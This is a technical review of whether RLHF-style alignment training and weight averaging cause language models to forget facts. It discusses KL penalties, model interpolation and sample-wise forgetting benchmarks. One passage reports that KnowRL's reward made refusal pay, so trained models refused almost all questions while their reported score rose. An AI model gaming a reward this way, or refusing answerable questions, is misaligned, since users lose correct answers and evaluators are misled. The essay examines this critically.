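*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tests five published methods for making models more accurate, using each to retrain Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Four of the methods start with supervised fine-tuning. All five end with preference training or reinforcement learning, the stage where a KL constraint would apply. The paper does not list the KL coefficients, so its results can't be tied to a particular β, but they show how much the last stage changed the scores. The table gives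 the percentage of all questions that each model answered correctly.

| Method | Type of last stage | SimpleQA before it | SimpleQA after it | TruthfulQA before it | TruthfulQA after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | DPO | 2.9 | 3.2 | 43.1 | 42.4 |
| FactAlign | KTO, a relative of DPO | 3.4 | 3.2 | 41.6 | 43.5 |
| KnowRL | GRPO | 2.9 | 3.2 | 40.1 | 40.3 |
| FactGRPO | Variant of GRPO | 5.4 | 5.2 | 23.6 | 23.1 |
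| FAITH | PPO | 4.6 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 17.0 |

The last stage changed accuracy by less than 2 points in every case. The untrained model scored 41.6% on TruthfulQA, so the low scores of FactGRPO and FAITH arose during their supervised stages. SimpleQA could show little forgetting because the untrained model declined 81% of the questions and answered only 34 of 1,000 correctly.

During its last training stage, the FactGRPO model lost 42 of about 193 correct answers on TruthfulQA and gained 38 others, so here too the net change was much smaller than the number of answers that changed. Some of these changes may be grading noise, since using a different judge model changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels.

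Better evidence on recall comes from a separate rerun of FAITH on Llama 3 8B. Amatya and colleagues tested this model on four sets of short questions before and after about 310 steps of PPO. The scores cover only questions whose answers FAITH's estimator predicted the model would know.

| Dataset | Before PPO (%) | After PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74.2 | 73.6 |
| NQ-open | 42.5 | 42.6 |
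| SciQ (science questions) | 65.7 | 67.1 |
| WebQuestions | 43.3 | 43.7 |

Reinforcement learning left average recall almost unchanged, as it did in the experiments with trivia questions and a KL coefficient of 0.2. The model almost never refused to answer, so refusals can't have hidden a loss of recall.

KnowRL shows how a reported gain can coincide with fewer correct answers. Its correctness reward is 2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal, so refusing has a higher expected reward unless the model is right more than two thirds of the time. In the reruns, models trained with a high learning rate or without the supervised stage refused at least 97% of questions by the end of training.

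The published KnowRL model refuses almost as often on SimpleQA. Amatya and colleagues tested it on 500 questions using KnowRL's own scoring, which excludes refusals. After training, the score rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but refusals also rose from 10% to 93%, and correct answers fell from nine to two. The researchers did not force this model to answer, so it may have lost the missing answers or only stopped giving them.

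## Averaging the weights of the models before and after training

Weight averaging is applied after training, unlike most of the methods so far, which try to prevent forgetting during training. It moves the trained model's parameters part of the way back to the reference model's. On tests of reading, translation and common sense, it reduced the drop in performance caused by RLHF while sacrificing less reward than a stronger KL penalty did. There is much less evidence about factual recall, and a large study found that merging models does not reliably reduce forgetting.

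### Interpolating between two models

The method needs two models with the same architecture, usually the reference model and the model that training produced from it. For every parameter, it takes a weighted average of the two values:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Here θ₀ stands for all the parameters of the reference model and θ₁ for those of the trained model. The mixing weight α runs from 0 (the reference model) to 1 (the trained model). A parameter with the value 0.40 before training and 0.50 after it becomes 0.42 at α = 0.2 and 0.45 at α = 0.5. The result is one ordinary model that takes no more compute to run than either original. Averaging requires no further training, so a developer can produce a series of models with different values of α and test each one.

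Averaging the weights of two separately pretrained networks normally produces nonsense, because each network stores the same ability in different weights. Averaging works after fine-tuning because both models come from the same pretrained network and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Researchers have often found that performance stays high along the straight line between the weights of two such models, which is called linear mode connectivity. This has not been proven to hold in general, so a given pair of models may not show it.

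### KL grows with the square of the mixing weight

Let D(α) be the KL divergence between the interpolated model and the reference model. It is zero at α = 0 and can't be negative anywhere, so α = 0 is a minimum and the slope there is zero. For small changes, the quadratic term is then the largest one left:

D(α) ≈ ½ · α² · δᵀFδ

Here δ is the change in the parameters, θ₁ − θ₀, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small step in each direction. Neither depends on α, so D(α) ≈ α² · D(1). Half the step produces about a quarter of the full step's KL, and a fifth of the step produces about 4%. The result is the same for forward and reverse KL.

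There is no reason to expect average reward to be flat at α = 0, so halving the step should roughly halve the gain in reward while cutting the KL to a quarter. A KL penalty gives the same trade-off. When β is large, doubling it halves the reward gained by the exact solution of the penalised objective and cuts the KL to a quarter. The smaller step loses this apparent advantage when we translate KL into accuracy, because Pinsker's inequality allows accuracy to change by up to √(KL/2), which is proportional to α. Halving the step therefore halves both the gain in reward and the largest loss of accuracy that the inequality permits.

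Averaging has one clear advantage in theory. The approximation holds for every prompt, so interpolation shrinks the change even on factual questions that are nothing like the alignment data, whereas a KL penalty acts directly only on the training prompts. If training moved the answer to an obscure trivia question by 0.04 nats, the interpolated model at α = 0.5 would differ from the reference by only about 0.01 nats on that question, even if it was not among the training prompts.

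The approximation becomes inaccurate when the change is large. The table shows interpolations between the reference model and two of the trained models from the earlier example about Australia's capital. Its values are based on the assumption that the logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities, change in proportion to α.

| α | KL predicted by the square law (% of full) | Reward for "Canberra": probability of "Canberra" | Reward for "Canberra": reverse KL (% of full) | "Canberra" nearly gone: probability of "Canberra" | "Canberra" nearly gone: reverse KL (% of full) |
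|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.68 | 6 | 0.36 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.79 | 35 | 0.11 | 61 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.90 | 100 | 0.01 | 100 |

For the model that now gives "Canberra" almost no probability, moving the weights halfway from the reference model produces 61% of the full KL, because reverse KL levels off as the probability of the correct answer approaches zero. The greedy answer changes from "Canberra" to "Sydney" at α = 0.14, so even a mixture with 80% of the reference model would get this question wrong.

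A simple rule covers such cases. Suppose that the reference model prefers the right answer to a particular wrong one by m in log-odds, and the trained model prefers the wrong one by w. The mixture prefers the right answer if

w / m < (1 − α) / α

At α = 0.5, averaging restores the correct answer if the trained model's preference for the error is weaker than the reference model's preference for the truth. At α = 0.2, the trained model's preference can be up to four times as strong. In the Canberra example it is about six times as strong, so averaging at α = 0.2 does not restore the answer. Similarly, an answer that training corrected stays correct only if the trained model's preference for it is strong enough to outweigh the reference model's preference for the old error. The averaged model can therefore be more accurate than either original if most of the answers lost in training were lost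 by small margins and most of those gained were gained by large ones.

All of this assumes that the logits move in a straight line, which isn't guaranteed in real networks. Each layer works on the output of the layer before it, so changes to several layers multiply, and a model halfway between the original and the trained one can in principle be worse than both.

Mixing is also directly related to the KL coefficient. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models (2025)* mixes the logits of the reference and trained models at each token, with a weight λ on the trained model. If the trained model is the exact solution of the penalised objective at some β, applying the same mixing to whole answers gives exactly the solution at β/λ, though mixing token by token only approximates it. With λ = 0.2, the equivalent coefficient is five times as large.

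If training reached the exact solution and weight averaging acted linearly on the logits, averaging would be equivalent to training again with a larger β, so it could not keep more facts at the same reward. Any advantage must come from the ways real training departs from this ideal, such as its side effects on prompts outside the training data.

### Averaging against a KL penalty

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) did find an advantage. They used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA, partly because its pretraining data are public. They fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, to produce the reference model, then aligned that model using Anthropic's preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

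Lin and colleagues mainly trained with rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the model trained on those answers. They repeated some of the experiments with PPO and DPO. They measured forgetting on seven benchmarks in three groups.

| Group | Benchmark | Task |
|---|---|---|
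| Common sense | ARC Easy and ARC Challenge | Multiple-choice school science questions |
| Common sense | RACE | Multiple-choice questions about a passage |
| Common sense | PIQA | Choosing the more sensible way to do an everyday task |
| Reading comprehension | SQuAD and DROP | Answering from a passage |
| Translation | WMT 2014 | Translating French into English |

None of the seven benchmarks tests closed-book recall. ARC comes closest because its questions require some school science, but it supplies the possible answers, and its group score also includes RACE, which supplies both possible answers and a passage. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025), a paper about pretrained knowledge, still lists the result as evidence of forgetting. Lin and colleagues' study is good evidence that RLHF lowered some scores and that averaging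 restored them, but it can't show that the model forgot facts.

The changes in scores during training support this caution. As the reward increased, reading comprehension and translation scores kept falling, while the common-sense score rose and then fell. Preference data about helpful and harmless replies are unlikely to have taught the model school science, so the early rise more probably came from better use of what the model already knew. Part of the later fall could likewise have come from poorer use of that knowledge.

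Lin and colleagues compared averaging with several other ways to reduce forgetting:

- stopping after two, four, six or eight rounds
- penalising changes to the weights
- training only low-rank matrices with LoRA
- penalising changes to the outputs
- using a moving average of the weights

All of the methods preserved more of the benchmark scores but earned less reward. Averaging the weights gave a better Pareto front between reward and benchmark scores than nearly all the other methods.

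Averaging the weights from before and after training gave better compromises than stopping early, even though early checkpoints are also close to the reference model. A small distance from the reference model is therefore not enough to get compromises this good. Training may take an indirect path, or training for longer may lead to a better direction in which to move the weights.

In PPO runs with the KL penalty coefficient β set to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, a larger β partly reduced the forgetting, but averaging was much more effective at any given reward. In the InstructGPT experiments, a stronger penalty also did not fully restore performance on SQuAD and DROP. The better result from averaging fits its theoretical advantage on prompts outside the training data.

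The comparison includes only three KL penalties, spanning a factor of four, so they trace a much shorter curve than the mixing weight, which can go to zero. Below β = 0.05, PPO collapsed before it reached its best reward, and the model suddenly began to refuse prompts or reply in incomplete sentences. Lin and colleagues also plotted benchmark scores against reward rather than measured KL, so their results don't show whether the averaged models retained more at the same divergence or needed less divergence for the same reward. Only the first would mean that KL is a poor guide to retention.

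Their recommended mixing weight is hard to interpret. They report that α = 0.2 consistently reduced the alignment tax without hurting alignment performance. But by their formula, the averaged model keeps only a fifth of the change from RLHF, so it should lose most of its gain in reward. The claim would be easier to believe if 0.2 were the reference model's share, because the averaged model would then keep 80% of the change, and the square law predicts 64% of the KL. Both settings are worth checking before using the recommendation.

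Averaging also competed well with replay, the method that had worked best for InstructGPT. For replay, Lin and colleagues added up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data to the training. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. By the paper's token counts, the largest replay set was 1.6 billion tokens, or about 0.13% of the pretraining data. A sample this small would miss most rare facts, whereas averaging doesn't require specifying what to protect. Averaging may therefore be better for retaining obscure facts, but these benchmarks can't test that.

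### A different mixing weight for each layer

Lin and colleagues next divided the network's 26 layers into an input, a middle and an output part, and averaged the weights of one part at a time. Averaging the input part improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, rather than trading one for the other. They saw the same pattern after PPO and DPO.

Their explanation uses a simplified model in which each task relies on many weak features, each of which can fail. If two models solve similar tasks with different features, the average has more features to draw on and fails less often. If the models share no features, averaging helps as much as doubling the number of features. If they use the same features, averaging doesn't help. If the tasks have no outputs in common, averaging leaves accuracy on both unchanged. Early layers handle things that all language tasks need, such as the meanings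 of words, so averaging those layers should help most.

The theory gives little reason to expect that averaging will improve factual recall. Naming a capital city and phrasing a polite refusal have few outputs in common, so the theory predicts that the averaged model will do no better at either task than whichever of the two original models is better at it. The theory also assumes that unrelated tasks don't interfere with each other, but such interference is probably how alignment training would damage factual recall.

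The practical method, Heterogeneous Model Averaging (HMA), gives each of the three parts its own mixing weight:

θ⁽ᵏ⁾ = (1 − αₖ) · θ₀⁽ᵏ⁾ + αₖ · θ₁⁽ᵏ⁾, for parts k = 1, 2 and 3

The average of the three weights stays fixed at α, which is meant to keep the amount of forgetting roughly constant. Within that limit, HMA optimises the weights for reward indirectly, by maximising the probability of about 2,000 high-scoring answers from the fully aligned model. It gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than plain averaging for all three training algorithms. Splitting the model into six or nine parts instead of three raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension. The search doesn't measure old abilities, so with more weights to adjust, it can raise the reward while weakening one of them.

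They also applied HMA to two larger public models, Zephyr-7B-β and Zephyr-7B-Gemma. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β with HMA | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
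| Zephyr-7B-Gemma with HMA | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score went up, but most of the gains are small and reported without a margin of error. The group that includes the science questions gained only 0.1 to 0.2 points. There may have been little to restore, and without the scores from before alignment we can't tell what share of any loss HMA recovered.

### Three kinds of averaging in WARP

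In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) built weight averaging into RLHF and measured KL throughout. They trained Gemma 7B with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. WARP averages weights at three points.

The first is in the KL penalty, where a moving average of the model in training replaces the fixed SFT model as the reference. WARP updates this average after every step:

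average ← 0.99 · average + 0.01 · current model

After 100 steps, the starting average still has a weight of about 37%. The penalty therefore limits how fast the model moves but not how far it can eventually go.

With the usual fixed reference, Ramé and colleagues found the expected trade-off between reward and KL. At β = 0, the KL reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, and they stopped the run. The reward levelled off at about −0.62 with β = 0.1 and at about −0.46 with β = 0.01 (higher is better). With the moving reference, the reward kept rising and was at least as high as with the fixed reference at every KL they compared.

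For the second average, they trained two models from the same start, changing only the order of the prompts, and combined the changes δ₁ and δ₂ by spherical interpolation:

θ = θ₀ + [ sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω ] · δ₁ + [ sin(λΩ) / sin Ω ] · δ₂

Ω is the angle between the two changes, and λ is the second change's share of the mixture. The angle was close to 90 degrees, so an equal mixture multiplies each change by 0.71 instead of the 0.5 used in an ordinary average. The combined change is then as long as the originals, while ordinary averaging shortens it by 29%.

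An angle near 90 degrees means that two runs with the same reward model and data moved the weights in almost unrelated directions. Much of the movement in a single run may therefore be unnecessary for the reward. If the two changes also affect the outputs independently, the square law predicts that ordinary averaging would halve the KL. Ramé and colleagues found that averaging lowered the KL, and that averaging more runs tended to lower it further. Spherical interpolation slightly increased the KL but gave a higher reward than either of the models it combined. Averaging may have beaten early stopping partly because checkpoints from one run share most of its unnecessary movement.

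The third average is the interpolation described at the start, from the combined model back towards the initial one. Ramé and colleagues tried mixing weights of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 and plotted each model's reward against its KL from the SFT model. At a given KL, the interpolated models always had a higher reward than the original training runs. Training for longer and then interpolating further back towards the initial model gave a higher reward even at low KL. Combining more runs, up to five, further improved the trade-off between reward and KL.

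The KL curves were convex in the mixing weight, so half the step produced at most half the KL, as expected if the square law is roughly right. The paper's appendix argues for this weaker limit, D(α) ≤ α · D(1), but its proof assumes that the mixture's probabilities are a weighted average of the parents' probabilities. If the logits change linearly instead, the limit can fail, as it does for the model that nearly lost "Canberra", where half the step produced 61% of the KL. Averaging over many prompts apparently hid any such cases.

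WARP repeats the procedure, starting each round from the mixture at α = 0.3. Results stopped improving after the third round. By then the method had used 46,000 training steps, compared with 9,000 for a single run, so its advantage comes partly from about five times as much training.

Ramé and colleagues tested the third-round model on six benchmarks alongside Gemma "7B" 1.1, a model that Google had already released.

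| Benchmark | Tests mainly | Gemma "7B" 1.1 (%) | WARP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| MBPP | Coding | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval | Coding | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| BBH | Varied hard questions | 53.1 | 58.8 |

The gain was smallest on MMLU, the only broad test of knowledge in the table. After a correction for guessing, the estimated share of known answers is 43.5% for WARP and 41.9% for the released model, Gemma "7B" 1.1. This comparison doesn't measure retention, because WARP didn't start from that finished model. WARP might score higher or lower than its own SFT model.

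The paper's main evidence on forgetting is therefore the KL itself, which Ramé and colleagues treat as a reflection of lost pretrained knowledge. This presupposes an answer to how KL relates to retention. Their fronts show that averaging yields more reward per nat of KL, but whether it also preserves facts depends on how closely KL is related to factual retention.

*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment (2024)* moves the averaging into every training step. The method combines each new update with the difference between the SFT model and its pretrained base. The first version merged the model's entire accumulated change, but training was unstable, so the final version merges only the latest update. The method pulls the model towards what SFT added to the pretrained model, so it could help keep the skills from SFT without restoring any facts that SFT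 itself had damaged.

### Mixtures that beat both parents, and merges that still forget

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu et al., 2025) interpolated between models from before and after alignment and found mixtures that were more accurate than both. The mixtures also recovered much of the calibration that alignment had damaged, so their confidence better matched how often they were right. The rule for log-odds shows how averaging can do both. It corrects new errors made by a narrow margin while keeping strong improvements, and it weakens exaggerated preferences. This doesn't require restoring lost facts, because a fact that the trained model merely ranks second is still in its weights.

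*MergeBench* (2025) is closer to a recall test, since its benchmarks include the closed-book questions of TriviaQA. But it merges several models that share a base model and specialise in areas such as mathematics, coding and safety. Each specialist brings its own side effects, so the merged model can lose facts that moving the weights back towards the reference model would have restored. The TriviaQA scores are useful for combining specialists, but they don't measure how much factual recall an aligned model would regain from averaging with its own starting point.

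Harmon and colleagues reach the least favourable conclusion, that merging has not so far reliably reduced forgetting across the training methods they studied. This need not contradict Hu and colleagues, who compare accuracy, whereas Harmon and colleagues count only lost answers. Suppose the reference and aligned models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the aligned model lost ten of the reference model's correct answers and gained ten others. A merged model that lost ten but gained 14 would score 64, which is more accurate than either model, but it would have forgotten as many answers as the aligned model.

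Their models may also be harder to merge. Besides ordinary instruction tuning, their study includes continued pretraining on code or mathematics and large-scale training for reasoning, which can move the weights much further than the short RLHF runs of Lin and colleagues. The square law and linear mode connectivity both become less reliable as the weights move further.

Merging with the starting model can nevertheless always reduce forgetting if α is small enough. At α = 0 the mixture is the starting model, which has forgotten nothing, and a small enough step away from it changes very few answers. Merging can fail in this case only if the α required is so small that the mixture also loses the new skill. The useful comparison is therefore forgetting at a given level of new skill, as in the fronts of Lin and colleagues. Merging with a different model does not guarantee any reduction, because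 neither of the merged models necessarily has the starting model's knowledge.

Some of the measured forgetting comes from the scoring, and no merge could remove it. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, so the same model can answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, the question would count as forgotten in a quarter of comparisons between the model and itself. Their correction for guessing removes part of this effect, but not the part that arises when the model's samples vary between two plausible answers.

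The choice of direction may matter more than any of these details. *AlignMerge (2025)* argues that ordinary merging treats all directions in weight space alike, although some matter much more for alignment than others. It uses the Fisher matrix to find and protect those directions. Averaging has the same problem with facts, because a single α undoes harmful and harmless changes in the same proportion. A researcher could compute the Fisher matrix on closed-book questions and undo mainly the changes that affect the answers. This would lose the main advantage of plain averaging, that nobody has to choose in advance which facts to protect.

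Interpolation also lets researchers plot retention against KL with unusually little compute, because it requires no further training. They could mix one aligned model with its starting point at ten values of α and test each mixture on the same closed-book questions. The curve would describe only one direction of change, so they would need several aligned models from the same start to find out whether equal KL means equal retention.

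## Comparing released models question by question

Developers often publish a finished model along with the checkpoint it started from, so anyone can give both models the same questions. Some of these finished models went through far more training than the models in the experiments so far. Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 such pairs. In most pairs, 3% to 13% of questions went from right to wrong, and a similar share went from wrong to right. They did not report KL divergence, and the pairs differ in so many other ways that the results can't show what caused the losses.

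### Counting changes in both directions

The comparisons used 12 mostly multiple-choice benchmarks and six sets of maths problems, divided into about 100 subjects. None is a closed-book test in which the model has to produce a fact unaided.

Harmon and colleagues argue that average accuracy is the wrong measure for facts, because knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They count individual questions instead:

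F = (questions right before training and wrong after) / (all questions)

G = (questions wrong before training and right after) / (all questions)

F is sample-wise forgetting, and G is "backward transfer." If accuracy is b before training and a after it, then F − G = b − a. Average accuracy falls from 80% to 70% whether the model loses 10 correct answers per 100 questions and gains none, or loses 15 and gains 5.

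Lucky guesses inflate both counts. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. Guessing then produces one right answer for every k − 1 wrong ones, so the share of questions guessed correctly before training is (1 − b)/(k − 1). Multiplying by the share answered wrongly after training gives the forgetting expected from chance:

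C = [ (1 − b) / (k − 1) ] · (1 − a)

If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, C is (0.2/3) × 0.3 = 0.02, or 2 points. The corrected forgetting is the raw loss F minus C, or zero if that is negative, so a raw loss of 10 points becomes 8 and one of 15 becomes 13. The same C is subtracted from gains, so a raw gain of 5 points becomes 3. The paper also uses the fall from 80% to 70% as an example but gives a corrected loss of about 6%, which appears to be an arithmetic error and is still in the ICLR 2026 version.

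A more serious problem is that the correction is too small. It treats a question that the model guessed before training as no more likely than any other to be answered wrongly afterwards, but a model that guessed on a question once will probably guess on it again. For example, a model with 80% accuracy on four-option questions gets 73.3% right without guessing and another 6.7% right by luck. Even if training did not change the model, three quarters of the lucky answers would be wrong on a second run, which would look like 5 points of forgetting. The formula removes only 1.3 of those points.

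Real models probably guess less randomly than this. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training left INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, largely unchanged, because its maths scores barely improved. It still lost 1.3% of questions and gained 1.4%. If they are right, noise accounts for roughly one percentage point of the measured forgetting in a strong model, and probably more in weaker models, which guess more often. They also recounted the changes using only questions on which two runs agreed both before and after training. The overall pattern stayed the same, so guessing probably doesn't explain the larger differences between models.

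### Losses at different stages of training

The table gives corrected losses and gains, as percentages of all questions, for some of the pairs.

| Training | Finished model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| More pretraining, on maths | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 |
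| Reasoning, from a base model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | LIMO 32B | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning about code, much data | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
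| Maths solutions, much data | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Harmon and colleagues call losses below 10% low and those from 10% to 20% moderate. By that standard, most of the pairs show low forgetting, and the researchers conclude that widely used training pipelines cause much less forgetting than earlier experiments would suggest.

The type of training data seems to matter more than the stage of training. Three of the models started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which makes them easier to compare. (The paper lists OpenMath2 among the models that started from an instruction-tuned one, but its tables give that model the base model's starting scores.) After correction for guessing, the base model answered 54.5% of the questions correctly. It lost about a fifth of these correct answers in Meta's own instruction tuning, about a sixth in DeepSeek's reasoning training, and more than half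 in OpenMath2's training, which was on maths alone.

Some of these losses are formatting errors rather than forgotten facts. For example, some of the models trained on code replied with a number when the test required a letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. *CapTrack* (2026), a test suite for forgetting, separates a model's underlying competence from its default behaviour and from its ability to follow a required format, whereas sample-wise forgetting combines all three.

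Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between SFT and reinforcement learning among released reasoning models. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, whose SFT runs forgot far more than their GRPO runs, but they trained both kinds of model from the same checkpoint on the same tasks. Released models also differ in their starting checkpoint and in the amount and variety of their data, which could easily hide an effect of the training method.

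The most closely matched released models are QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill Qwen 32B, which was trained with SFT on another model's answers. Both started from Qwen2.5 32B. QwQ lost 5.4% of questions and the distilled model lost 6.0%, with QwQ losing less in seven of nine subject groups. The difference is in the expected direction but far smaller than the gaps in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Their SFT models were trained on a single narrow task, which may be why they forgot so much more than a model trained on DeepSeek's broader data.

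### Culture, knowledge and the effect of size

Instruction tuning and reasoning training caused unusually large losses in two groups of subjects, "Culture" and "Knowledge". Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% of the Culture questions and 20.6% of the Knowledge questions during instruction tuning. The next table shows the losses for Qwen2.5 Instruct models of four sizes, again as corrected percentages of all questions in each group.

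| Subject group | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 11.7 | 16.5 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| Knowledge | 6.8 | 15.0 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
| Liberal arts | 8.7 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Science and technology | 6.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| All groups | 8.5 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

The names of the first two groups are misleading. The two tasks in Culture are judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and choosing a film similar to those in a list. Both require some facts about athletes or films, but the second also depends on what counts as similar. Knowledge has four parts. Two are MMLU subjects, "global facts" and "miscellaneous", which do test stored facts. The other two are counting the objects named in a prompt and answering questions about a short story in the prompt. A model could do well on both of these without knowing anything about the world beyond the meanings of words.

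Most of the factual questions are in the other two groups. Liberal arts covers 19 MMLU subjects, including history, geography and law. Science and technology covers 24 more, along with the difficult science questions of GPQA. Losses in these groups are much smaller than in the Knowledge group and shrink as the models grow. The 32B model initially answered 81.9% of the liberal arts questions correctly and lost 5.3% of all the questions in that group, so it kept roughly 94% of its correct answers. This 5.3% loss is probably a better estimate of how instruction tuning affects recognition of academic facts than the 15.3% loss in the Knowledge group.

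The Knowledge scores also vary in a way that is hard to explain by factual knowledge alone. Before instruction tuning, the 14B model scored 76.9% on this group after correction, higher than the 32B model's 69.4%. After tuning, the 14B model scored 57.9%. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to have learned fewer common facts, so at least part of the 14B model's 23.4% loss may come from how it handled the counting or story questions. Harmon and colleagues released every model's answers to individual questions, so other researchers could check this by scoring the two MMLU subjects separately.

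Larger models lost less overall, especially as a share of the questions they initially answered correctly. The 3B model lost about 17% of these and the 32B model about 9%. The Qwen2.5 Coder models showed the same trend during instruction tuning, with losses falling from 13.0% of questions at 3B to 8.4% at 32B. Culture questions were an exception in both families. Larger models may store facts more robustly, but they also guess less often, which reduces false forgetting.

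The liberal arts scores show why counting individual questions is useful. The 32B model lost 5.3% of these questions and gained 4.6%, so its average accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Some of these changes are noise, but INTELLECT-2 lost only 1.2% of questions in this group, so noise probably doesn't account for all of them.

The models in these pairs also received different prompts. The base models' prompts included several worked examples, and on MMLU these models answered without writing out any reasoning. The instruction-tuned models received no examples and reasoned step by step before answering. This was reasonable, because base models often fail to follow instructions without examples. But it means every comparison between a base and a tuned model measures a change of prompt as well as a change of weights. The gains in particular may reflect better elicitation more than new knowledge.

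### GPT-4's exams

OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of school and professional exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that the training had not substantially changed the model's capabilities.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4, however, it stated that RLHF does not improve exam performance and that "without active effort" RLHF lowers it. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI made that effort for GPT-4. It did not say what the effort was, but mixing in pretraining data, as it had done for InstructGPT, is an obvious candidate. The equal averages therefore show that a developer who tries to prevent losses on exams can do so. They are not evidence that RLHF is harmless by default or that a KL penalty prevented the losses.

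OpenAI published only scores for whole exams, so the number of lost answers is unknown. Many of the exam questions also require calculation or reading, so a gain in one of these skills could offset a loss of facts.

### Closed-book scores of reasoning models

A more recent comparison, *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025), does include closed-book recall. It tested eight pairs of released models on PopQA, each made up of an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model from the same family. The prompt asked for the answer alone, and the score was the accuracy of the most common answer across three runs.

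The reasoning model scored higher in seven pairs and about the same in the eighth. In the Qwen2.5 32B pair, the instruction-tuned model's accuracy was 25.2% and the reasoning model's was 38.6%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.0%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.3%. Both versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 42.9%.

These results are evidence against the idea that extensive reasoning training generally makes models worse at recalling facts. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reasoning model's advantage to better access to facts that both models store. But the comparison doesn't measure retention, because the instruction-tuned model isn't necessarily the checkpoint the reasoning model started from. Both models could have lost facts that their shared base model could recall.

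### What differs within a pair

Zhang and colleagues warn that comparisons between released models are observational and do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because each model may have gone through several stages of training. For the same reason, these comparisons do not isolate the effect of a KL penalty. Most published comparisons start from the base model, so they also include facts lost during SFT, before any KL penalty was applied. Testing the checkpoints immediately before and after RLHF would avoid this problem, if the developer has published both.

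Differences in training data also make released models hard to compare. A developer who uses a broad mixture of data may also train for longer, use a different learning rate and apply a different penalty. If the model forgets less, nobody can tell from the finished weights which choice was responsible. The data may also include questions similar to those in the benchmark, which would refresh some facts and make retention look better than it is for facts the training never touched.

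Harmon and colleagues did measure one kind of distance, the size of the change in the weights relative to the size of the original weights. They used it to explain why some models merge badly. Comparing it with their forgetting scores for models with 7 billion parameters gives a surprising result. (They give the weight change for s1.1 without a model size, so the table assumes that it applies to the 7B version.)

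| Model | Change in weights (%) | Questions lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 0.6 | 7.7 |
| OpenThinker | 1.8 | 12.6 |
| OpenThinker3 | 20 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 87 | 7.6 |

The weights of Qwen2.5 Coder moved more than a hundred times as far as those of s1.1, yet the two models lost almost the same share of questions. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and their training data differed greatly. But the result agrees with the toy experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, in which KL predicted forgetting much better than changes in weights did.

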